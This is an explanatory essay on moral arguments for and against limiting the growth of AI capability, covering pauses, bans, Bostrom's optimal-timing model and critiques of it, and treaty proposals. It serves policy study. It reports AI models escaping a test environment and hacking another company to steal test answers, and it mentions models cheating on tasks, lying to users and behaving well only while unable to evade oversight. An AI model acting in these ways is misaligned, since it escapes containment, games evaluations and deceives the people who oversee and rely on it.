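# Moral limits on the scaling of AI capability, and what scaling trends say about them

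## What is being limited, and by what kind of reason

Developers make artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable by using more computation and using it better. Since 2023 a growing number of scientists, politicians and, more recently, heads of AI companies have argued for limiting this growth in capability, at least temporarily or above some level. Opponents answer that delay would cause deaths or leave the technology to worse actors. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the leading AI developer Anthropic, uses the term capability restraint for deliberately steering, slowing or stopping the growth of AI capability. The term covers measures ranging from one firm postponing a training run to a worldwide ban.

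The best-known early demand was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No such pause followed. In October 2025 the institute gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. A week later more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). On 12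 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The same day David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a pause by law.

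### Training and scaling

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between them has a number called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person. The model processes an example, and the algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Training repeats this process a vast number of times.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model through billions or trillions of pieces of text and other material, and a language model learns to predict what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge, which still needs a good deal of shaping to become a useful assistant.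 Researchers judge a base model by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

The later stage includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results on tasks and penalise it for bad ones. For some tasks the reward comes from people who compare answers, while for mathematics and code it can often come from a program that checks the answer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. So the same stage adds ability and shapes conduct, and it would be hard to slow one without affecting the other. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

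Scaling, in the narrow sense, means increasing training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), the amount of training data, and the model's size (roughly its number of weights). Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's loss from these quantities. People also use the word more loosely to include computation after training, as when a "reasoning" model works through intermediate steps before it answers. These models tend to do better on hard problems when they can take more steps.

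Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, yields the same capability from less compute, and it can outweigh a difference in scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which beats GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Anyone who proposes to limit "scaling" therefore has to say whether the limit applies to compute or to capability, however a developer achieves it. The question has become more pressing with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of building its successors. Amodei thinks this has been the main cause of a drastic acceleration since about the summer of 2026.

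Capability has no natural unit, so two stand-ins are common. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it.

### Capability and alignment

Capability is what a system can do. Alignment is how well its aims and conduct match what its developers and society intend. A system can be high in one and low in the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still find its way through the level, but it had learned the wrong goal. Its training scores would not have revealed this, because going to that spot and collecting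 the coin took the same behaviour during training.

A misaligned agent in a simple game harms nobody, but the danger of misalignment grows with what a system can do and the access people give it. Amodei argues that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but that a group of AI agents with greater capabilities and a similar degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. If developers could reliably detect and correct misalignment, the case for limiting capability would be much weaker, though some of it would remain because people can misuse a perfectly obedient system. Developers can't yet do this, but they can choose not to increase capability.

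Carlsmith describes each AI developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it can build safely. The task is to keep the frontier within the range. Safety research widens the range, and restraint holds the frontier back in the meantime. People can accept this framework and still disagree about how much restraint is needed. Carlsmith notes that someone who believes AI development is safe by default might put no upper limit on the safety range. At the other extreme, some people expect an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, if development continues on its present course.

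### Kinds of restraint

The proposals differ in what they would stop and in what would allow it to start again.

A ban forbids a kind of system outright. The closest example is the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute proposed in October 2025. Its signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably". The signatories disagree about whether this is a ban. One, writing in Asia Times, presented it as a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Both descriptions are fair, because the prohibition could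 be lifted but would amount to a permanent ban if scientists never reached that consensus.

A pause halts some kind of training or development for a set time or until a condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause was narrower than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, explains that the letter did not mean halting AI research in general or withdrawing products already on the market.

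Pacing means slowing the growth of capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says training and technical progress would continue under his plan, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast".

A limit on scaling can last until a condition is met, with no fixed end date. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Such a rule would slow nobody down if the milestones were reached early, but would amount to an indefinite pause if they were never reached. Carlsmith prefers a rule like this to a single long pause, because he doubts that anyone will solve the safety problem once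 and for all and thinks each new level of capability needs its own standard and decision to proceed.

All of these can bind many developers at once, but one company can also hold back alone. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to do this. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead", using its head start for safety work without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Companies also hold back in smaller ways that don't require rivals to join. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

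A person can also want the means to slow AI development without wanting to use them yet. In their statement of July 2026, the employees took this position, asking for technical and governance tools but not asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

### Four kinds of reason

People who back the same measure may have quite different grounds for it, and the grounds determine what would change their minds.

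Prudential reasons appeal to our own safety, where "our" can refer to one person, a company, a country or everyone now alive. Mark Beall, who signed the call for a prohibition, gives such a reason in the endorsements that Hardin collected. He writes that when researchers warn of extinction, "prudence demands we listen".

A consequentialist judges an act by its results, counting the good and harm to everyone it affects. When the risk is extinction, consequentialist and prudential reasons usually favor the same choice, but they can conflict. For example, a man with a fatal illness has a strong prudential reason to want faster AI progress if it might lead to a cure in time, even if the haste is bad for the world as a whole.

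Deontological reasons concern what people may do to one another. On this view, some acts wrong others whatever the result, such as breaking a promise or exposing people to a grave danger they never agreed to. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, complains that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity "if this is OK". His complaint is about permission, so proof that the systems were safe would not fully answer it. The call for a prohibition seems to reflect concern about both danger and consent, since scientific consensus bears on the danger and public buy-in bears mainly on consent.

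Reasons of character are based on the kind of people we should be. On this view, restraint is part of living well, as are humility and a sense of what is enough, and critics usually accuse developers of hubris or greed. Beall adds a reason of this kind right after his appeal to prudence, saying that superintelligence without safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris".

Mixtures like Beall's are normal, and a single decision can rest on any of the four. Carlsmith lists several motives a developer might have for dropping out of the race. It might hope to ease the pressure on everyone else, which is a reason about results. It might have decided that it is unacceptable to be the one who destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway. That reason is deontological, since by assumption the result is no better. Or it might want to act on the policy it hopes everyone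 in its position would adopt, without expecting them to. This last motive resembles Immanuel Kant's view that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

Suppose a company asks one of its engineers to run the training of a new model. She thinks the model carries a small chance of killing a great many people. She also thinks that if her company holds back, a rival will train an equally powerful model three months later with worse safeguards. If she is right, refusing makes nobody safer, including her, and leaves the world slightly worse off, so prudence and consequentialism both favor going ahead. She admires scientific ambition and sees nothing vain or greedy in building powerful machines, so she has no reasons of character to refuse either. She may still refuse because she believes that nobody may risk the lives of people who have not accepted the risk. If a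 colleague objects that the rival will risk those lives anyway, and more carelessly, she can agree and reply that the wrong will then be the rival's and not hers.

If the rival stops its own project, the colleague, who cared only about results, no longer has an argument for going ahead and may well come to agree that the company should wait. Her view does not change, because it never depended on the rival.

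Real objections are seldom so easy to classify. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* recounts. He could have meant that he feared for his own safety, that the odds are bad for the world, or that it is wrong to take the gamble at all, whatever the odds.

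### Whose interests count

Judging an action by its results requires deciding whose interests count. The person-affecting view, in the strict form relevant to this dispute, counts only the interests of people who exist now. The impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist. Extinction is a disaster on both views, but a much larger one on the impersonal view, because the loss includes every later generation as well as the remaining lives of the some eight billion people alive now. The deaths of the present generation can then be a small part of the total loss.

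The choice matters even more for judging what would be lost by waiting. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve human lives, then people who die during a delay miss all of it, and on the person-affecting view nothing makes up for their loss. In Carlsmith's summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the question for present people only and finds at most a fairly short slowdown worthwhile. Carlsmith considers leaving out future people "a morally glaring omission", and giving them weight makes him more willing to wait. But each year of delay also carries some risk of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic from which civilisation never recovers, and safe superintelligence might reduce that risk. Even someone who counts future generations in full therefore has to ask how much each extra year would improve safety.

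## The case for pressing ahead and the cost of delay

People who want AI capability to grow as fast as possible usually start with the people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses this figure to argue that life without superintelligence is dangerous too. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, each year of delay would allow about 62 million of them. The true number would be lower, because new treatments take time to pass clinical trials and reach people, and the cures might not come. But even a tenth of 62 million is more than six million deaths a year, so anyone who proposes a delay has to show that it would bring a comparable benefit.

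### Progress and the burden of proof

This argument belongs to an older tradition that treats technical progress as the main source of human welfare. In 1800 no country had a life expectancy at birth much above 40 years. The world average is now about 73, and most of the gain came from inventions such as vaccines, sewers, fertiliser and antibiotics. When a government blocks a new technology to avoid an obvious harm, nobody can identify the people the technology would have saved. Supporters conclude that societies tend to forbid too much, and that anyone who wants to forbid a technology should bear the burden of proof.

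The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the case for pressing ahead most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He listed the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until someone shows it to be safe, among the enemies of progress. He called it "a form of murder" when people die because AI that could have saved them was held back. A year later, Amodei described the benefits he hoped for in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, summarizes its central idea as a century's worth of scientific progress compressed into a decade. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

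Häggström criticised Amodei in 2026 for insisting that pushing forward on capability was the only option, but by September Amodei was calling for a slower pace. Others have become firmer in their support for pressing ahead. Under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter wrote that he would go further than Bostrom, because a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress.

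People disagree about whether delay harms people or only fails to help them. One person who argues that it harms them compares a government that stops AI companies to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. An opponent replies that nobody blames a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure, since the disease killed the patients. The surgeon comparison fits a legal ban fairly well, but it fits a company that chooses to hold back much less well, because nobody is forcing the company. The comparison also assumes that the operation endangers only the patient, which people who favor restraint deny.

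The record of past technology is weaker support for pressing ahead than it seems, because people survived the failures of earlier inventions and learned from them, which would be impossible after an extinction. Bostrom grants that superintelligence might well kill everyone and, without relying on that record, asks whether people alive today could still be better off going ahead.

### Surgery and roulette

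Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a person who declines to play roulette is safe, and prefers the comparison of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation could kill the patient, but without it the patient faces a small risk of death each day that eventually proves fatal. Whether and when to operate depends on how risky the surgery is, how fast the disease is advancing, whether a better surgeon may soon be available and how good life would be afterwards. Bostrom makes a similar point about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, which argues that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. He replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

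Bostrom's first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus the median age. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the average is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years whenever x is below about 97%.

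The general version uses two death rates, m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so here m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. Two weights, q₀ and q₁, stand for the quality of a year of life before and after. An immediate launch is worth (1 − x)·q₁/m₁ and no launch is worth q₀/m₀, so launching is better when

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀).

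If life afterwards were twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. Much smaller benefits would still justify a large risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years to average remaining life, bringing it to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life were also twice as good.

Bostrom has objected to descriptions of the 97% figure as an "acceptable" risk. He claims only that, on these assumptions, a launch below that risk raises life expectancy. The figure is also less relevant to policy than it looks, because it compares launching today with never launching, while most people who want restraint want to launch later and more safely.

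### How long to wait

Suppose that someone could launch superintelligence at any moment, that launching it carries a risk P of killing everyone, and that safety research lowers P at a relative rate of k per year.

Waiting slightly longer has two benefits and one cost. People live through the extra time, which is worth one life-year per person per year. The risk also falls by kP a year, and each unit of probability is worth a life of 1/m₁ years, so this gain is kP/m₁. Against that, a share m₀ of people die each year before the launch, and each of them loses an expected (1 − P)/m₁ years. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the benefits equal the cost:

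1 + kP/m₁ = m₀(1 − P)/m₁.

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for P gives

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀).

It is better to wait until the risk falls to this level, P. Delay beyond that point loses more life than it saves. A starting risk of P₀ takes (1/k)·ln(P₀/P) years to fall to P.

With a starting risk of 50% and k = 0.1, the threshold is about 19% and the wait is 9.5 years. With k = 0.5, the threshold drops to under 5%, but the risk falls so quickly that the wait is only 4.8 years. With k = 0.01, the threshold is 69%, which is above the starting risk, so the best choice is to launch immediately. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because very fast safety research soon brings the risk down to the threshold, while very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during a delay.

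Bostrom reaches the same rule by finding the launch date that maximizes expected life-years. His table looks slightly different because he measures progress as the fraction of the risk removed each year. A fall of 10% a year is k = 0.105 and gives a wait of 9.4 years, while a fall of 50% a year is k = 0.69 and gives 3.9 years. A k of 0.5 is a yearly fall of 39%. A commenter who recreated the table found one error. For a starting risk of 95% that falls 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

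In the 9.4-year case, launching at once would give people an average of 700 years of life, and waiting would raise that to about 910. But about a fifth of the people alive at the start die during the wait, and the launch still has a 19% chance of killing everyone else.

Some readers objected that 1,400 years is arbitrary, and that a million would have produced "launch immediately" almost everywhere. A million years would have that effect on the choice between now and never, where the threshold would approach 100%, but not on the waiting rule. Even if a successful launch abolished death, so that m₁ were zero, the wait would only shrink from 9.4 years to 9.1. Once the benefit is large, its exact size hardly matters, because the aim is to live long enough to receive it. The wait depends mostly on the current death rate, which is well known, and on how fast the risk would fall, which is close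 to a guess.

The wait gets shorter each year because the threshold stays fixed while the risk falls, so a 9.4-year wait becomes an 8.4-year wait one year later. This answers another commenter's worry that people could repeat the calculation every year, get the same answer, and never stop waiting. Bostrom does see a practical danger of repeated delay, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to put the launch off for decades.

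### Impatience, better lives and caution

In the basic model, a year of life in the thirtieth century is worth as much as one lived next year. Bostrom then adds three complications one at a time. The table gives his waiting times for four combinations of starting risk and safety progress. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 50% a year | 20% risk, falling 10% a year |
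|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 8 months |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | Launch at once |
| Aversion to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 1.1 years |

Discounting means valuing benefits less the later they come. This matters a lot here because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice an ordinary remaining life, rather than 35 times as much. The same arithmetic lowers the threshold for launching now rather than never from 97% to about 44%. So the 97% figure, the most quoted in the paper, depends on people valuing the distant future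 as much as the present, which few seem to do in practice.

Making life after the launch twice as good raises that threshold back to about 72% and shortens the waits. Making it a thousand or ten thousand times better would add little more, because people must survive to enjoy it. Bostrom also notes that if the improvement is large enough, discounting favors an earlier launch instead of a later one, since an impatient person wants the better life soon.

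Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years. Bostrom accounts for this aversion to risk with a standard formula from economics, using a value estimated from studies of how people value length of life. Under this formula, doubling a person's life-years makes them only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet. Risk aversion lengthens most of the waits again, but not by much. If the risk of universal death started at 50% and fell 10% a year, a person this cautious would still launch when it reached 20.6%.

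### Why he would pause late

So far the model assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety improves at a steady rate. Neither assumption is realistic, so Bostrom divides the future into stages. In the first, nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not sharply distinguish from superintelligence. Safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects this to bring a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", until the easier problems are solved.

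He assumes the risk falls in stages, at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. With a 50% starting risk, the best pause after AGI arrives ranges from under four months to about four years across his eight scenarios, and is most often 1.3 years.

That figure is the combined length of the first two stages. Waits of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in Bostrom's results, and each marks the end of a stage. The length of the pause therefore depends largely on how long he assumes the windfall will last. His more general conclusion, that a month of delay helps most when safety research is most productive, doesn't depend on those particular stage lengths.

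The stages can also make it worthwhile to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is ten years away by default, the present risk is 50%, and safety work before AGI lowers it by 5% a year. Bostrom calculates that a decision-maker who could bring AGI forward should do so immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. On his assumptions, the risk at launch would still be about 26%, compared with about 16% after the full ten years and the same pause. But the launch would come ten years earlier, and people would otherwise have kept dying during those years. The result assumes that the only drawback of rushing to AGI is losing the safety work that would have been done in the skipped years. The case for hurrying would be weaker if haste also made the system more dangerous or left nobody able to pause for 1.3 years.

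When a system can be tested, the question becomes what evidence should trigger a launch, rather than when to launch. In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails its test 30% of the time. These tests can identify a very risky system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and hold back after failures.

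In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly. Expected benefit rises in all eight scenarios, by at most 4%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to how crude and infrequent his tests are. He adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

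The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate before launch. The pause should be shorter if near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and could be much longer if medicine defeated ageing without superintelligence. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, cutting the death rate when AGI arrives to a level that gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years extends the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people also discount the future by only 1.5% a year.

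### The old, the sick and the poor

Many people have far more or far less than the average of 40 years left to live. In the basic case of a 50% risk that falls 10% a year, the rule gives a wait of about four months for a person with 10 years left and almost 13 years for a person with 60. People in poverty or pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. So Bostrom expects the best launch date to be earlier for the old, the sick and the poor than for people who are young and comfortable.

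Bostrom then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. It gives extra weight to the groups who gain most from speed, which makes the best date even earlier. He finds that this holds for poor countries too, because people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

The strongest objection Bostrom considers is what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view the young have the stronger claim, because an early launch might cost them the rest of their seventy years, so the best launch date would be considerably later. Bostrom answers that life seems complete by old age mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss, which superintelligence might remove. He cites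 a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a delay in advanced AI for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want it sooner for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

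Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down between having the capability and deploying it at full scale, when a short pause could do the most good. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead by pausing, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months, and he worries that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

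Unlike Andreessen, he accepts that a pause could save lives. But he disagrees with people who want to slow down well before AGI, because he thinks time spent at that stage adds less to safety. Following the motto requires knowing when that stage is over. Someone who thinks the newest models are already close to AGI could cite the motto as a reason to slow down now.

In the paper, Bostrom considers only people who exist now and sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether AI systems have moral status. He treats the launch date as something a person could choose, although nobody controls it. He says the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In the forum version he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and in the discussion he says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He regards it as one part of a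 more plausible view, and thinks it useful to work out each part's implications separately.

### What the model leaves out

Häggström finds these caveats too convenient. He calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and disown it when someone objects. Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people to care about the far future, so Häggström thinks he should answer for choosing to publish this analysis before one that also counts future people. Bostrom replies that philosophers routinely explore positions they don't hold, and that he has already written several papers from the impersonal perspective.

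Both have a point. The condition is in the subtitle and the abstract, so a careful reader will see it. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, noticed that it is missing from some of the paper's most memorable sentences. For example, the conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating the condition.

Writers also disagree about what existing people want. Häggström suspects that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, and the answer might depend heavily on people's age and health. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues more generally that people want things a count of life-years leaves out. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.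 Bostrom agrees, but replies that AI might help people understand the world better, and that a wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he postponed. That last reply seems too quick, since people alive now have this wish. Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss whether humanity would consent to the risk.

Other critics accept the focus on existing people's welfare but think the model has too few outcomes, since a launch either gives everyone a long, healthy life or kills everyone. One commenter imagines a few powerful people controlling the AI and keeping everyone else in permanent servitude. Many would consider that worse than death, and any real chance of it would lower the risk worth taking. Another points out that the benefits might not reach everyone. If only billionaires got the extra centuries, average life expectancy would hardly move from 40 years.

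Another complaint is that Bostrom works out what would happen if medicine cured ageing without superintelligence, but never estimates how likely this is. The omission matters most to young people, who have decades in which a cure might come. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

One commenter challenged the idea of judging a launch by life expectancy by comparing it with killing 97% of humanity, for certain, so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as in a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone, yet almost anyone would call the killing monstrous. It is arguably the better option, because it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers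 match, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on considerations that aren't in the model.

The same commenter also measured how far the results depend on ignoring future generations. He kept Bostrom's basic model but assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to improve later generations' chances of a good future. Every launch that had been immediate in the table was then delayed by at least four years, and many dates moved back by ten to twenty. With a 20% starting risk that falls 10% a year, for example, the selfish optimum is to wait eight months, for an average of 1,120 years of life. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, by which time the risk of extinction has fallen to about 6%. These averages understate the sacrifice, because in the model about a quarter of the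 people now alive would die during the 11 years, compared with fewer than 2% in the eight months.

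## The case for stopping until safety is shown

People who want to halt AI development think anyone who wants to build a more capable system should first have to show that it is safe. Andreessen and others who favor speed would instead put the burden of proof on those who object.

### What the advocates ask for

The open letter of March 2023, best known for proposing a six-month pause, also set a standard of proof. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard similar to the one for a criminal conviction. The more a system could affect the world, the more confidence they wanted before anyone built it. If the laboratories didn't stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute counts more than 31,000 signatures.

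The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on superintelligence with no time limit, to be lifted only when there is scientific consensus and public buy-in. It is one sentence long and specifies neither a compute limit nor an enforcer, which probably helped it attract a wide range of supporters. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Harry and Hinton, an AI pioneer, alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. By August 2026 about 134,000 people had signed. One supporter, in *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, takes it to forbid any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, a good deal of current AI work could continue. A later declaration, *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), keeps both conditions and adds a ban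 on systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) go furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They predict that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. They want a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms worldwide.

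Even so, they don't seem to want humanity to give up superintelligence forever. They would use the time to make some people much more intelligent, because they think solving alignment takes researchers who never talk themselves into a plan that won't work. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on altering biological brains, because scientists would first have to develop the enhancements and the enhanced people would then have to do the research.

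Four other MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty for such a halt (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some developers had already exceeded the upper limit, including China's DeepSeek, whose reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

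Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a compute limit would fail otherwise. On the estimate they use, algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

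They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems, experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse. This could take decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but don't want to rely on it being enough. They also note that world leaders could always end a long halt early.

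In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes forbidding AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that designs proteins better than any chemist is intelligent but narrow, so people can control it as a tool. A system with all three properties at the level of the best humans could replace people altogether. He would cap the compute used to train and run AI, and make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for any harm. He does not think solving alignment would be enough, because a few companies could still use obedient superhuman systems to take over most of the economy. He thinks humanity might one day choose to go further, but only deliberately and together.

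If AI tools can deliver most of the medicine and science that people hope to get from superintelligence, a halt would cause far fewer deaths than Bostrom's model implies. Carlsmith likes the idea of steering AI towards safer designs, but he suspects people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes.

### The argument and its opponents

The argument for a halt starts from the premise that safety work takes time. A model acquires its goals in training, and researchers can't reliably read or edit them. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers had not solved by 2025. Users could still prompt models into producing forbidden material, and models still cheated on tasks and lied to users. Companies that can't fix these faults seem unlikely to be ready for superintelligence by the time they can build it.

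Safety work also has to continue at each new level of capability. A weak model may behave well only because it couldn't get away with behaving badly, so some problems may appear only when a system can deceive or overpower the people who oversee it.

At that level an error would be permanent, because nobody would survive to learn from it. Small risks also accumulate. If developers pass through ten levels of capability, each with a 2% risk of extinction, the total risk is about 18%.

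Advocates conclude that developers should not move up a level until they have shown that the next level is safe. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce dangerous abilities, so advocates want developers to stop well before one might. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

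Some opponents deny that an error could be so serious. They regard AI takeover as science fiction and expect society to correct AI's failures as it has corrected those of other technologies. Researchers are divided. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. Other opponents take the dangers seriously but trust society to build defences in time. Supporters of stopping reply that some attacks, perhaps with engineered viruses, may always cost less than defending against them, and that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may succeed before the defences are ready.

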